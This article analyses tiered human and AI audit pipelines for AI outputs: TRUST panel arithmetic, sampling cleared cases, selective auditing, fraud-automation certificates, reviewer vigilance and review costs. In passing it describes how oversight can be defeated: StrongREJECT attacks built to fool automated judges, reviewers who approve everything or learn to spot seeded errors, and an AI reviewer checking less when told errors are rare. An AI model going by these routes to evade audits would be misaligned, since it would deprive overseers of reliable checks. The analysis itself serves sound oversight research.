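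The experiment did not compare TRUST with and without the students while keeping the segments and automated tiers the same, so its results don't show how much the students added. It also used only 20 traces, one from each of two models on ten problems, so a single trace changes accuracy by 5 percentage points. The arithmetic word problems also differ from the medical and legal cases for which TRUST is meant to use human experts.

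The F1 scores also need careful interpretation because they depend on which verdict counts as positive. Elsewhere in the paper, Huang and colleagues estimate that 70–85% of reasoning segments are correct. If "correct" is the positive verdict and 80% of segments are correct, someone who approves every segment without reading it gets an F1 of 0.89. TRUST's low Brier score suggests that it did better than that, since approving everything with certainty would score 0.20, but an F1 of 0.89 alone would not show this.

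### Five experts and a quorum of four

TRUST relies on votes from multiple people. In Huang and colleagues' numerical example, five experts review a segment, and the panel succeeds if at least four vote correctly. Huang and colleagues again assume a human error rate of 30%, and also assume that 10% of experts are adversaries who always vote for the wrong verdict. The reported success probability is about 0.847, but their formula gives less than half of that.

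A randomly chosen expert votes correctly if that person is honest and makes no mistake, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The chance of at least four correct votes out of five is

5 × 0.63⁴ × 0.37 + 0.63⁵ = 0.291 + 0.099 = 0.391

Small changes to the assumptions do not reproduce the printed figure. The result is 0.528 without adversaries, and it would be 0.837 even if three correct votes were enough and every expert were honest.

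Under TRUST's voting rule, a segment passes only if approvals make up at least 66% of the vote. With five equally weighted experts, even a sound segment needs four approvals, so two rejections are enough to stop a faulty one. The panel is therefore strict, and a probability of 0.391 does not mean that it gives a wrong verdict 61% of the time. The table shows this strictness for the same error rates and several panel sizes.

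| Experts | Approvals needed | Sound segments that pass | Faulty segments that fail | Right by simple majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 69.1% | 69.1% | 69.1% |
| 5 | 4 | 39.1% | 93.4% | 73.3% |
| 7 | 5 | 48.7% | 93.0% | 76.6% |
| 9 | 6 | 55.8% | 93.0% | 79.3% |

Expanding a panel from three experts to five makes it much more likely to reject sound work, because approval then takes four votes instead of two. This may be acceptable when missing an error would be very serious. But if 80% of the segments are sound, the five experts give the right verdict on only half of all segments. Requiring only a simple majority would raise that to 73.3%, although it would let through 26.7% of the faulty segments instead of 6.6%.

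Under TRUST's assumed error rates, three model judges, each wrong 5% of the time, together fail on 0.7% of segments, while five experts deciding by majority are wrong on 26.7%. Sending an average segment from the models to the experts would therefore make the audit much less accurate. The human tier improves accuracy only if the models are wrong on more than 26.7% of the segments that reach it.

Human review could improve accuracy on the escalated segments, because those are supposed to be the difficult ones. If the models got half of them wrong, a majority vote of five experts would raise accuracy on them by 23.3 points. With 5–10% of segments escalated, accuracy across the whole audit would rise by 1.2 to 2.3 points. But TRUST's papers don't report separate error rates for models and people on the escalated segments, so they don't establish whether human review improves accuracy.

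Larger panels help when members make mistakes independently. For honest experts deciding by majority vote, Huang and colleagues give upper limits on the error rate of 57% for a panel of seven and 19% for a panel of 21. The exact rates are 12.6% and 2.6%, so anyone who planned staffing from the upper limits would hire far more experts than necessary. But the exact rates are too low if a difficult case misleads many experts in the same way.

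### Accuracy as the reviewed share grows

A pipeline can also rank cases by how likely they are to be wrong, so that people review the likeliest errors first. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) estimates how quickly accuracy rises with this approach. FOLIO and MALLS are datasets that pair English text with translations into first-order logic, a formal language for statements such as "every student has a teacher". Two reviewers with training in logic checked 275 FOLIO entries and 100 MALLS entries and found wrong translations in 42.5% and 42% of them, respectively.

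The MALLS result suggests that human review can itself be unreliable, since the 100 entries came from a test set that its creators had declared human-checked. Such a label is weak evidence of accuracy unless someone has measured how many errors the checkers catch. The two trained reviewers also disagreed at first on whether the translation was correct in 9.1% of FOLIO entries and 7% of MALLS entries, and settled these cases by discussion.

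In the method that Brunello and colleagues propose, a language model marks each entry "yes", "no" or "?" and suggests a correction for those marked "no" or "?". A person then reviews malformed outputs first, followed by the entries marked "?", "no" and "yes", in that order. The study simulated this human review instead of measuring it with real reviewers. The simulated person corrects every error in each entry they reach, using the reference translations that the two reviewers had prepared.

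| Method | FOLIO: share reviewed for 90% accuracy | MALLS: share reviewed for 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original translations, random order | 76% | 76% |
| New translations by the model, random order | 61% | 29% |
| Model's corrections, suspicious entries first | 20% | 5% |

The results are for Gemma 4 31B, the best of the three models tested. The first row can be calculated from the initial accuracy. If a fraction a of the entries is initially correct and a reviewer who makes no mistakes checks a random fraction r, accuracy becomes a + (1 − a)r. For FOLIO, where a is 0.575, accuracy reaches 0.90 when r is 0.76.

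The last row combines the model's corrections with the reviewer's. On MALLS, accuracy rises 32 points, from 58% to 90%, after a person reviews 5% of the entries. Correcting 5% of the entries can add at most 5 points, so the model must have contributed at least 27. Describing this result as 90% accuracy from 5% human review would credit the reviewer with the model's corrections. On FOLIO, the gain is 32.5 points, of which the reviewer can have added at most 20.

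Real reviewers would also add less than the simulated one. If 10% of the FOLIO entries they reviewed were still wrong afterwards, final accuracy would be 88% instead of 90%. The ordering may work less well on other data, since Brunello and colleagues chose it after seeing how accurate each group was on these datasets. They recommend testing it on a small labelled sample before using it elsewhere.

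The entries marked "yes" made up about half of each dataset and were more than 97% accurate. Reviewing the other half perfectly would therefore bring total accuracy to at least about 98.5%, and the remaining errors would all be in the unreviewed half. On a third dataset, whose translations were already correct, the model's changes lowered accuracy by up to 5%.

### A randomised trial in breast screening

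None of these studies randomly assigned real cases to a tiered pipeline and then followed up the ones it cleared. MASAI, a trial led by Kristina Lång of Lund University, did something close to this in Swedish breast screening. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, where two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, a program scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. Two radiologists read the scans that scored 10, and one radiologist read each of the others.

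| | AI-supported screening | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Scan readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |

With AI support, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. Cancers that appear between screenings are a better test of what the system missed, and there were slightly fewer of them in the AI group. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial met its goal of showing that AI support was not worse by more than a fixed margin. In both groups, 98.5% of healthy women were correctly cleared.

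MASAI supports using a machine to decide which cases should get a second human reader. It did not test whether a machine can clear scans without a human reader, because a radiologist read every scan. The radiologists also saw the AI's risk scores and its marks on suspicious areas, so the trial cannot show how much of the benefit came from better-targeted second readings and how much came from showing radiologists where to look.

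## Checking the cleared cases and the reviewers

Escalation cannot catch a wrong verdict that the machine gives with high confidence. The pipeline clears the case, no person sees it, and its record looks like that of a sound case. Reviewing the escalated cases doesn't help estimate how many such errors there are. Suppose a pipeline clears 9,000 of 10,000 cases, and reviewers find that the machine was wrong on 400 of the 1,000 escalated ones. The cleared cases could contain no errors or 900, and the reviewers would see the same results. They can't apply the 40% error rate to the cleared cases, because the pipeline escalated the other cases for looking doubtful. The calibration set gives an estimate, but only for the period its cases came from.

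To close this gap, the auditor draws a random sample of the cleared cases and has people review them. If they find 6 errors in 300 cases, the estimated error rate is 2%, or about 180 errors among the 9,000 cleared cases. The binomial upper bound on the true rate is about 3.9% at 95% confidence.

### Sampling by stratum

A simple random sample may contain very few cases of a rare or risky kind. The auditor can instead divide the cleared cases into groups (strata), review a larger share of some, and weight the results back to the whole:

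error rate = Σ (N_s / N) × (k_s / n_s)

N is the total number of cases, N_s the number in stratum s, n_s the number reviewed there and k_s the number of errors found.

*On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) uses this method on a cybersecurity benchmark. Language models had labelled the materials for 1,400 of its tasks as consistent or inconsistent. Two reviewers independently checked 90 of these tasks without seeing the labels, in a sample that deliberately over-represented tasks labelled inconsistent. They found two wrong labels, both among the 25 tasks sampled from a stratum of 149. Weighted by stratum size, the error rate is (149/1,400) × (2/25) = 0.85%, or about 12 wrong labels among the 1,400. The unweighted rate is 2/90, or 2.2%.

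The 0.85% is very uncertain, because the other 65 reviewed tasks had to represent 1,251. Even if those 65 had been a simple random sample, finding no errors would be consistent with an error rate of up to 4.5%, or 56 more wrong labels. The paper rightly does not treat 0.85% as an upper limit.

Weighting also helps when a program has flagged part of the sample for review. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) sampled 500 claims that an automated verifier had passed. A screen flagged 22 of them, and people also reviewed a random sample of 120 from the other 478. The paper reports the two groups separately because pooling them would overstate the error rate, but it has a placeholder instead of the rate for the random sample. If reviewers found 11 errors among the 22 and 3 among the 120, pooling would give 14/142, or 9.9%. Weighting each group's rate by its share of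 the 500 claims would give 0.044 × 50% + 0.956 × 2.5%, or 4.6%.

Early audit results can help decide which records to audit next. In *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), a Qwen model labelled LinkedIn records for a statistical analysis, and auditors checked 650 of them. They found 73 records that the model should have flagged and 14 that it had flagged wrongly, a ratio of about five to one. Across all the records, the paper estimates about 21 misses per false flag, presumably because the unflagged group is large and each audited record from it represents many others. Misses caused about 91% of the bias in the analysis, so the next audits should go to unflagged records.

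When both groups matter, the paper uses Neyman allocation, which gives each group a number of reviews proportional to N_s × √(p_s(1 − p_s)), where N_s is the number of verdicts in the group and p_s is its expected error rate. For example, suppose 8,000 highly confident verdicts have an expected error rate of 0.5% and 2,000 less confident ones have 5%. Of 400 reviews, the first group gets 226 and the second 174, compared with about 320 and 80 in a simple random sample. Neyman allocation reaches the same precision with about 28% fewer reviews. But the auditor has to guess the error rates beforehand, and if they guess zero for the confident group, none of the cases the audit is meant to check will be reviewed.

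### Letting spot checks move the threshold

Random audits can also adjust the threshold while the pipeline is running. Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, have an expert review every case below the threshold and spot-check a small random share of the cases above it. Each error the expert finds changes the threshold by

η × (1 − π − α) / π

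where η is the step size, π is the probability that the case would get a review, and α is the share of the machine's errors that may escape review. With 5% spot checks and α at 10%, an error found in a spot check raises the threshold by 17η. An error below the threshold, where π is 1, lowers it by only 0.1η. The steps are so unequal because each error found in a 5% sample represents about 20 errors, 19 of which nobody saw.

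The expected share of errors that escape then differs from α by at most (1/η + 1/γ)/n, where γ is the spot-check rate and n is the expected number of errors the machine makes. This bound holds even if the cases change or the confidence scores are poor. With η and γ both at 0.05, the margin is 4 percentage points after 1,000 errors but 40 points after 100, so the guarantee is weak for a pipeline that rarely errs. The system also learns slowly from spot checks. Gibbs and colleagues prove that in the worst case, getting ten times closer to the best possible trade-off takes about 1,000 times as many cases, rather than the usual 100.

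Three versions of the method were tested on human-labelled responses to unsafe requests, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. All three stayed close to the target on SORRY-Bench, which has 7,040 responses. Two slightly exceeded the target on StrongREJECT, which includes attacks designed to defeat automated judges.

### Fresh audits in fraud operations

*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) studies how many random audits a fraud team needs before a model may act alone. The model scores each transaction, automatically approving those with low scores and blocking those with high scores, and analysts decide the rest. A random share of all transactions is also audited, regardless of score.

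The team may automate a range of scores if

U + L × age ≤ α

where U is an upper bound on the error rate from the audits in that range, age is the average age of those audits, L is the most the error rate could rise per period, and α is the limit. Score ranges that fail the test stay with the analysts. The bound allows for the many thresholds and periods tested, so the chance of ever certifying an unsafe range stays below a set limit.

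Deng gives an example from one day of online payments. The team had 6,643 usable audits of low-scoring transactions, which were 15 days old on average and included 85 frauds. With L set to zero, the upper bound was 1.906%, just under the 2% limit. The system approved 2,777 of the day's 3,267 transactions and sent the other 490 to analysts, who also audited 308 of the approved ones. Analysts therefore reviewed 798 transactions, or 24.4% of the day's total. The fraud rate among approved transactions turned out to be 1.48%, which the team could not have known that day.

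Deng varied the audit rate on this dataset, IEEE-CIS, with labels arriving three days late. The figures for total human review are Deng's, and the other two columns are calculated here from them.

| Audit rate | Total human review | Cases analysts must decide | Audits of automated cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 27.0% | 23.2% | 3.8% |
| 10% | 23.2% | 14.7% | 8.5% |
| 20% | 29.5% | 11.9% | 17.6% |
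| 30% | 37.6% | 10.9% | 26.7% |

At first, more auditing reduces the total because it provides the evidence to automate more cases. Raising the audit rate from 5% to 10% adds 4.7 points of audits but removes 8.5 points of cases from the analysts' workload. Raising it from 10% to 20% adds another 9.1 points of audits and removes only 2.8 points of cases, since most of the cases that can safely be automated already are.

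On the other two datasets, ULB-Worldline (European card payments) and Elliptic++ (Bitcoin transactions), low audit rates left nearly all cases to human reviewers. The last column shows the minimum number of audits needed to certify a single threshold at 95% confidence if none of them found fraud.

| Dataset | Test cases | Fraud limit for approvals | Audits at a 5% rate | Fraud-free audits needed |
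|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | 334,125 over 112 days | 2% | about 149 a day | 149 |
| ULB-Worldline | 140,021 over 24 hours | 0.1% | about 292 an hour | 2,995 |
| Elliptic++ | 13,123 over 12 time steps | 2% | about 55 a step | 149 |

The minimum sample could come from one day of IEEE-CIS data, more than ten hours of ULB-Worldline data, or about three of the twelve steps in Elliptic++. The sample actually needed is several times larger because Deng tests dozens of thresholds, and any fraud in the sample raises the required size further.

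### Delayed labels and drift

A fraud label may arrive only when a customer disputes a payment, so the team has to judge today's risk from older cases. On ULB-Worldline with a 10% audit rate, certificates were available 25.4% of the time when labels arrived immediately, 12.1% with a three-hour delay, and 2.9% with a seven-hour delay. With delayed labels, the team has fewer and older usable audits, but analysts still have to do the audit work immediately.

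The allowance for drift, L, matters just as much. In the example above, the bound was only 0.094 percentage points below the limit and the audits were 15 days old on average, so this threshold would fail if the team allowed for the fraud rate to rise by more than about 0.006 points a day. Across the whole IEEE-CIS test, an allowance of 0.05 points a day reduced automation from 84.4% to 5.4%, and an allowance of 0.1 points a day reduced it to zero.

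The audits alone cannot determine L. Deng proves that without some assumption about how fast the error rate can change, past audits are consistent with a current error rate of 0% or 100%. Estimating L from each dataset's history didn't work either, because the audits were too sparse. Someone has to choose L and defend the choice, and setting L too low can make the guarantee false.

This study simulated all its audits and delays on public datasets, without analysts, and treated every audit label as correct. Human review on ULB-Worldline averaged 46.0% of transactions but reached 100% in the busiest periods, so averages can be misleading. The guarantee is based on the number of frauds rather than their value. On the same dataset, fraud's share of the approved value was about three times its share of the approved transactions.

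### Reviewers who approve everything

A reviewer who approves everything can look accurate. If 70–85% of segments are correct, as Huang and colleagues estimate, that reviewer is right 70–85% of the time, compared with 70% for the honest reviewer in their calculations. Escalated segments are probably correct less often, which would lower the accuracy of approving everything, but the problem remains wherever most cases are sound.

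TRUST's payment scheme could favour a reviewer who approves everything. In its numerical example, a correct vote earns 6 units and a wrong vote loses 8 units up to half the time. If wrong votes are penalised half the time, an honest reviewer who is right on 70% of segments earns 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 0.5 × 8 = 3.0 units per segment. If 80% of segments are correct, a reviewer who approves everything earns 4.0. Huang and colleagues expect approving everything to become unprofitable once the reviewer's reputation has fallen far enough. But they define reputation as a running average of correct votes, which would settle near 80% for this reviewer and 70% for the honest one.

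Reviewers who approve everything can greatly weaken a panel. TRUST uses five experts, four of whom must approve a segment, and assumes that each honest expert errs 30% of the time. A faulty segment then passes 3.1% of the time if all five are honest, 8.4% if one approves everything, and 21.6% if two do.

To expose reviewers who approve segments without reading them, Huang and colleagues propose planting known errors at three levels of difficulty. Obvious errors include arithmetic contradictions, and subtle ones include flipped signs and confused units. The hardest take expert knowledge to catch, such as a drug that the patient must not take. An honest reviewer should miss more of the hard errors than the easy ones, while someone who doesn't read the segments approves nearly all of them at every level. Huang and colleagues report no test of this potential solution.

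A few obvious seeded errors are enough to identify a reviewer who isn't reading, because one who normally catches 70% of them would miss five in a row only 0.2% of the time. Measuring a reviewer's skill requires more errors, about 80 of similar difficulty to estimate a 70% catch rate to within 10 points.

The catch rate can also correct the result of a random audit. If reviewers catch 70% of the seeded errors and find 14 real ones, the sample probably contains about 20 real errors. This works only if the seeded errors are as hard to find as the real ones. If they have unusual formatting or arrive on a regular schedule, reviewers can learn to spot them, approve everything else, and still have a high catch rate. It is safer to seed real cases with errors modeled on mistakes that earlier audits found. Even then, as *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out,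 seeded errors measure only how well reviewers find the kinds of error that somebody thought to include.

### Rare errors

Even honest reviewers miss more errors when errors are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a visual search experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that more accurate AI can therefore make checking more expensive. But the share of all images with a missed target still fell from 3.5% to 0.3% in Wolfe and colleagues' experiment.

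This effect is a particular problem for random audits of cleared cases, which should contain few errors. If 2% of the cleared cases are wrong and reviewers miss 30% of those, the audit will show an error rate of only 1.4%. Mixing the audit sample with escalated cases, without telling reviewers which is which, would make errors more common in their queue.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before they reported one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Radiologists and airport screeners showed no reliable difference from novices. The shift was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right, probably because they kept hearing that there had been nothing to find. Effects were larger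 in small studies, which may reflect publication bias, so the average shift may be overstated.

Seeded errors can reduce the problem as well as measure it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students look for rare letters among similar shapes, and added images that always contained a target. After each added image, the students saw where the target was. In one experiment, detection in the ordinary images rose from 68.0% to 75.6%.

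The benefit did not extend to other kinds of target. When students searched for both T and O but all the extra images contained the same letter, they became no better at finding the other letter. Eye tracking showed that they inspected about as many items as before but looked first at those resembling the more frequent target. An auditor who plants only arithmetic errors may therefore train reviewers to look for arithmetic errors. Planting enough faulty cases to make a difference also adds work, since raising their share from 2% to 10% takes about nine planted cases for every 100 real ones.

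Timing reviewers may not reveal that they are missing rare problems. In *No stone unturned*, people rotated virtual cubes to find a shape on their sides. They missed more of the rare targets even though they spent no less time on cubes without a target. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* and attribute most of the misses to drifting attention, which a timer might not detect.

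Searching for shapes is different from checking an argument, so these effects may not be the same size in AI audits. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a closer example, a study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent. They felt confident while missing defects that caused no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a specific fault.

An AI reviewer can also check less when it expects fewer errors. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), the experimenter told Claude Sonnet 5.5 how often another AI's financial briefs were wrong and had it check them. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so checking all nine lines was worthwhile only if the error rate was above 4.5%. The model checked more as the stated rate rose. Telling the model judges in a pipeline that errors are rare may therefore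 lead them to check less.

### Deference to the machine

The drop in corrections among assisted raters suggested that reviewers who see the machine's verdict may accept a wrong answer even after reading the case carefully. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% when the suggestion was correct to 19.8% when it was wrong among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A human reviewer in a good pipeline also sees mostly correct verdicts, which could build the same trust.

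Training in AI doesn't seem to prevent this. A randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, compared doctors who received some wrong advice from a language model with doctors who received only correct advice. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, the doctors with only correct advice scored 84.9%, and those with some wrong advice scored about 14 points lower. Both groups had AI advice, so this difference doesn't show whether wrong advice is worse than none. However, a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, found that wrong advice lowered accuracy below the unaided level.

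A trial with real patients gives a more reassuring result. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers looked for signs that doctors had copied a chatbot's assessments, but could hardly distinguish the notes of doctors who had its help from those of doctors who did not. This comparison tests for a general change in the notes, so it could miss a few serious mistakes that doctors accepted. An audit team can test for deference directly by planting the same kind of error in two sets of cases, attaching the machine's approval to only one set, and comparing how many errors its reviewers catch in each.

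## What tiered review costs

The expected cost of auditing a case is the sum of what each tier contributes:

C = Σ s_t × c_t × k_t

Here s_t is the share of cases that tier t reviews, c_t is the price of each of those reviews, and k_t is the number of reviewers per case. Huang and colleagues put the price at $0.001–0.01 for a rule-based check, $0.01–0.10 for a model judge and $1–10 for a human expert. Like TRUST's volumes, these are design figures. The table uses values near the middle of each range.

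| Tier | Share of segments | Price per review | Cost per segment, one reviewer | Cost per segment, five experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checks | 65% | $0.005 | $0.003 | $0.003 |
| Model judges | 28% | $0.05 | $0.014 | $0.014 |
| Human experts | 7% | $5 | $0.350 | $1.750 |
| Total | 100% | | $0.367 | $1.767 |

Human reviewers account for 95% of the total cost with one reviewer per segment and 99% with a panel of five. Auditing a ten-segment trace would cost $3.67 on average with single reviewers and $17.67 with panels. Using three model judges instead of one would add less than 3 cents per segment.

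The total depends almost entirely on the price of human review, which is the least certain figure. With one reviewer per segment, the human tier could add from $0.05 per segment audited (if 5% are escalated at $1 each) to $1.00 (if 10% are escalated at $10 each). Huang and colleagues give a second set of prices in the same paper, with human review at $0.50–2.00 and rule-based checks at $0.01–0.05. Using the midpoints of those ranges lowers the total to about $0.12 per segment, with human review making up 72%. Their cost formula adds a base fee and scales the price with a segment's complexity, but they give no values for either.

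### The pay behind the price

At $5 per segment and 60–300 seconds per review, an expert brings in $60 to $300 an hour, or $100 at three minutes per segment. TRUST passes 70% of its fees to auditors, so if the client pays the $5, the expert earns $70 of that $100.

In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of models on professional tasks, experts took 109 minutes on average to review a model's work, which cost $86 at median wages, or about $47 an hour. This average covers many occupations and leaves out employers' overheads, so a physician or lawyer would probably cost more. TRUST's $5 price leaves some room for that, but its second price list, at $1.25 for three minutes, does not. An expert would bring in $25 an hour and keep $17.50. Both figures are below the $27 an hour that *DocHRL* (Yousif, Singh and colleagues, 2026) assumes for people who only sort documents by type.

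Even the higher price, $10, buys less than 13 minutes of work at $47 an hour. The two-hour review that TRUST's "min-hrs" estimate allows would cost about $95.

### When a review pays for itself

Let L be the cost of a wrong verdict, c the price of a review, and a_M and a_H the chances that the machine and the reviewer are right about this case. Accepting the machine's verdict has an expected cost of (1 − a_M) × L. Escalating costs c + (1 − a_H) × L. Escalation is therefore cheaper when

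(a_H − a_M) × L > c

A $5 review that raises the chance of a right verdict by 20 percentage points is worth its price only if an error costs more than $25. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, people were 10.8 points more accurate than the AI rater on the escalated sentences. Those reviews would be worth their price only if an error cost more than nine times the price of all the ratings on a sentence.

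The rule applies to each case separately, so many reviews can lose money even when the average gain is good. If escalated cases gain 20 points on average but those just below the threshold gain only 5, reviewing the cases just below the threshold is justified only if an error costs more than $100.

The same reasoning applies to each additional reviewer. Suppose the model judges are right on half of the escalated segments, and experts have TRUST's assumed rates of error and dishonesty. One expert is then right 63% of the time. This gain of 13 percentage points costs $5, so it is worthwhile if an error costs more than $38. Going from one expert to three, who decide by simple majority, adds 6 points for another $10, which is worthwhile only if an error costs more than about $165. Going from three to five is worthwhile only above about $240. A pipeline could therefore start with one expert and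 reserve panels for cases where an error would be very expensive.

### Chow's rule and the reviewer's own errors

The break-even rule is related to one that C. K. Chow published in 1970 for systems that may decline to classify an uncertain case. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) restates Chow's rule for two classes. If an error costs 1 and a rejection costs c, the system should decide only when the probability of the more likely class exceeds 1 − c. If a review costs $5 and an error costs $25, c is 0.2, so the system escalates when its confidence is below 80%.

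Chow's rule treats a rejection as a fixed cost, so it in effect assumes that the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer errs at a constant rate e, the threshold falls from 1 − c to 1 − c − e. TRUST's assumed human error rate of 30% lowers the threshold from 80% to 50%. A judge that chooses between pass and fail is always at least 50% confident in its choice, so it should escalate nothing at these prices. If an error costs $100, the threshold falls from 95% to 65%. Both the original rule and the adjusted one require calibrated confidence, because they compare it directly with a price.

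An audit also needs to weight errors differently, because passing a dangerous fault can do far more harm than flagging sound work. In an earlier paper on character recognition, Chow (1957) gave each kind of error its own weight. Suppose the reviewer is always right, a missed fault costs $500 and a false alarm costs $10. A $5 review of a "pass" is then worthwhile if the chance that the judge is wrong is more than 1%, while a review of a "fail" is worthwhile only if that chance is more than 50%.

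Yousif and colleagues include the reviewer's errors in their cost equation for document classification:

C = C_i + (1 − P_h) × E_r × C_f + P_h × C_h + P_h × E_h × C_f

C_i is the cost of running the model, C_f the cost of a wrong label, and C_h the cost of human review. P_h is the share of documents sent to human reviewers, E_r the model's error rate on the documents it keeps, and E_h the reviewers' error rate. If a wrong label costs 100 units, a review costs 2.25 and reviewers are wrong 4% of the time, an escalated document costs 6.25 units on average, with 2.25 for the review and 4 for reviewers' mistakes. A document should therefore go to a person only if the model has more than a 6.25% chance of being wrong.

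With Yousif and colleagues' best standard classifier, the lowest-cost threshold gives a cost of 3.09 units per document, compared with 6.25 if people review everything and a little under 8.7 if nobody does. They chose the thresholds on the test documents, which somewhat favours escalation, and they assumed the human costs and error rate rather than measuring them.

Assuming a constant error rate is still a simplification, since a physician may be excellent on medical segments and no better than chance on legal ones. Methods for learning to defer drop this assumption. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), the cost of deferring depends on the case, the right answer and the expert's answer, so the system can learn which cases a particular expert handles well. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) gives a version with an explicit deferral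 cost.

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) prove in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* that the best rule for two classifiers is to defer when the second one's accuracy advantage exceeds the cost of using it. Using only the first classifier's confidence is good enough if the second is equally reliable on all inputs, but it can fail if the second is a specialist. For example, suppose a judge's confidence is 60% on both a medical and a legal segment, and the physician who reviews escalations would be right 95% of the time on the medical segment and 50% on the legal one. A confidence threshold would escalate both or neither, although escalation would raise accuracy by 35 points on the medical segment and lower it by 10 on the legal one.

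Low confidence is also a poor reason to escalate a case when the labels themselves are noisy. The first classifier is unsure, so the system gets a second opinion that is no better. Human review could have the same problem, because people disagree more on the cases that automated judges leave undecided. The drawback of learning to defer is that the auditor needs past cases with both a reviewer's verdict and a reliable answer, ideally for each specialty.

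### A large saving that mostly disappears

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, applied a cost-based threshold to content moderation. They trained a small model to predict when a language model's label is wrong, using the language model's answer probabilities, its stated confidence, and whether it called the evidence or the policy inconclusive. They estimated that a review costs about 0.64 times as much as an error, based on reviewers' pay and the business lost when customers leave.

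For GPT-4o-mini on about 900 text labels, 150 of them wrong, the reported cost is $127 with no escalation, $138 with a threshold on answer probability and $38 with the learned rule. The $38 cannot be the full cost. If 150 errors cost $127, each error costs about $0.85 and each review about $0.54, so the learned rule's 148 reviews alone cost about $80. The formula counts the saving from each caught error twice, because it leaves the error out of the missed errors and then also subtracts its cost.

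The table corrects this. The number of errors caught comes from the published F1 scores, and the calculation assumes that reviewers are always right.

| Rule | Escalated | Model wrong on these | Reported cost | Reviews plus missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never escalate | 0 | – | $127 | $127 |
| Threshold on answer probability | 339 | 119 (35%) | $138 | about $210 |
| Learned rule | 148 | 105 (71%) | $38 | about $118 |

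The learned rule is still the cheapest, but it saves about 7% compared with never escalating, instead of 70%. When a review costs 0.64 times as much as an error, the break-even rule implies that escalation saves money only if the model is wrong on more than 64% of the escalated cases. The model's error rate is barely above 64% on the cases the learned rule escalates. It is far below 64% on the cases escalated by the threshold on answer probability, so that threshold loses money.

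An automated tier can also fail to justify its cost. *Cost-Aware Hierarchical Multi-Agent Ransomware Detection and Family Attribution* (2026) added a language-model reviewer to a deterministic detector and used it on 31.1% of 12,439 cases. In a single run, the mean cost rose from 6.65 to 14.07 internal units, while F1 improved by only 0.0041. That could be worthwhile if a missed attack is expensive enough, but the money might be better spent elsewhere in the pipeline.

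### Why cheaper models save so little

If the model judges in the TRUST example were free, the cost per segment would fall from $0.367 to $0.353, a saving of less than 4%. With panels of five experts, the saving would be less than 1%. Reducing the human share from 7% to 5% would save 10 cents per segment, seven times as much as making the models free. Spending ten times as much on model judges would still lower the total cost if it cut the human share by more than 2.5 percentage points.

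Model prices are already tiny compared with human ones in the published estimates:

- *An Auditable Pipeline for Fuzzy Full-Text Screening in Systematic Reviews* (2025) reports less than $5 in model fees for about 200 documents, or under 2.5 cents each.
- Yousif and colleagues put a document at $0.0017 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and $0.004 with GPT-4o-mini, compared with $2.25 for a person.
- *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025) estimates $54.90 for a human review of a research proposal and $0.0046 for a model's comparison of two proposals. Comparing every pair among 70 proposals takes 2,415 comparisons and costs about $11, while one human review of each costs $3,843.

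These figures come from different tasks, so they don't show how fast prices are falling. But automated checks already cost so much less than human review that a further fall in their price would hardly change a pipeline's total cost if the same share of cases still went to humans.

A cheap tier in front of an expensive one easily pays for itself. *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026) gives the condition for automated screening as C_J < (1 − ρ) × C_L, where C_J is the price of screening a case, C_L is the price of a full review and ρ is the share of cases escalated. If a model judge costs $0.05 per case and an expert costs $5, the judge only has to settle more than 1% of cases to save money. However, the condition leaves out the cost of errors that screening misses. Suppose 20% of cases are faulty, and the judge escalates 90% of those and 10% of the sound ones. It escalates 26% of all cases and misses faults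 in 2%. Screening and review cost an average of $1.35 per case, and at $25 per error, the missed faults add another $0.50.

If people review every output, the time they spend reviewing limits the savings, however cheap the model is. *Counting the Bandages* calculates this limit for GDPval, where experts needed 404 minutes to do a task themselves and 109 minutes to review a model's version. Even a model that worked instantly could make the process only 3.7 times as fast.

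### Costs outside the formula

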